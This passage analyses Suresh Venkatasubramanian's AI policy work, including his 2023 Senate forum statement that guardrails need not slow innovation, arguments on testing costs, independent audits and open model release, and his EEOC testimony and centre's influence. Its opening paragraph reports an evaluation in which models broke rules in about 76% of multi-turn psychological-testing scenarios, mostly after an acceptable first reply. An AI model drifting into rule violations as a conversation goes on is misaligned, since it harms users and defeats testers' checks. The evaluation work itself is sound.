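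Conversation length mattered a great deal. In scenarios about psychological testing, the models broke a rule in their first reply 24% of the time. When the first reply was acceptable, they broke one later 69% of the time. Overall, they broke a rule about 76% of the time (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.69). A tester who read only the first reply would have missed two thirds of the failures.

### Do guardrails slow innovation?

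On 24 October 2023 Venkatasubramanian spoke at a forum on innovation that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held with three other senators. In his statement, Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, called the supposed conflict between equity and innovation "a false choice". He argued that work on the harms of AI had itself produced useful inventions:

- Research on discrimination led to tools for testing and correcting models. IBM distributes one of his own methods, almost certainly the data repair from his paper with Feldman.
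- Scientists have used tools for explaining AI to understand patterns that it found in chemistry and astronomy.
- Privacy research lets the Census Bureau publish statistics about places while protecting the people who live there.

These examples support paying for research more than they support making rules. Only the census tools were clearly made to meet a legal duty to keep people's answers confidential. He also exaggerated when he said that privacy technology lets us "have our cake and eat it too", because the Census Bureau protects people by adding small random errors to its figures. An error of five people hardly matters in a city of 500,000, but it is 10% of a village of 50.

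His argument about incentives is stronger. Managers had told him repeatedly that their companies would lose out if they adopted careful practices and their competitors didn't. Suppose testing a product costs $1 million, and the delay loses the company $2 million in sales to a competitor that doesn't test. A company that tests alone is $3 million worse off. If the law makes both companies test, neither loses sales to the other, and each pays only the $1 million for testing.

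This works less well for small companies. A $1 million test costs 1% of revenue for a company that earns $100 million, and half of revenue for one that earns $2 million. Venkatasubramanian wanted more competition and asked Congress to create a National AI Research Resource so that more people could afford to build AI. That would lower the cost of building a product, but not necessarily of testing it. Duties proportional to the risk, as in the Blueprint, would probably help small companies more.

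Venkatasubramanian also compared rules for AI to lanes on a road. He grew up in a town where lanes "were merely suggestions", which made traffic much slower. The comparison suits common technical standards better than it suits tests for discrimination, because drivers benefit from the lanes they keep to, whereas the maker of a hiring program pays for tests that mainly benefit applicants.

He was more definite than in March about who should check the tests. He said companies should show their work to an independent authority or a body accountable to the people, so a consultant the company can fire would probably not be enough. He rejected the objection about trade secrets, saying that makers of cars, planes and drugs already show their work without losing their secrets.

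His view on access to the most powerful AI is harder to defend. He wanted it to be available to everyone, partly because security experts have learned that systems become safer when anyone can stress-test them. That works when the owner can repair the system afterwards. If a company releases a model for download, it can't recall the copies, which is why Matheny had urged caution. But outsiders can test a model without getting a copy, as they did at the hacking conference Venkatasubramanian cited as an example.

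### Influence on policy

In January 2023, Venkatasubramanian testified before the EEOC, whose officials could already enforce the law. DCI Consulting's *EEOC Hearing on Employment Discrimination in AI* reports that the hearing lasted more than four hours and had nearly 3,000 attendees. He told the commissioners that he had spent a decade studying how automated systems may discriminate in employment and in judging workers' performance. Any effect the testimony had on enforcement probably didn't last, because the commission later retreated from disparate-impact cases.

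Venkatasubramanian joined the board of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, in the month the Blueprint came out (Data & Society, 2022). He and his Brown colleague Serena Booth co-chair an AI and Algorithms Subcommittee that answers government requests for information, according to Brown University's CNTR. He also advises the Paragon Policy Fellowship, through which students work on technology policy for local governments.

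None of this shows that the centre has changed a law. The accounts of its database come mostly from the centre, the university and a funder, and they include no named legislator who has used it to write or amend a bill. Lazovich told Brown University that they were "hoping" it would become useful to legislators and their staff. There is more evidence that the centre's teaching has had results, though this also comes from the centre. One former student on the project now works full-time as a technology policy analyst, and another is finishing law school. Venkatasubramanian said he had come to realise how "invaluable" the project was for students interested in AI policy.
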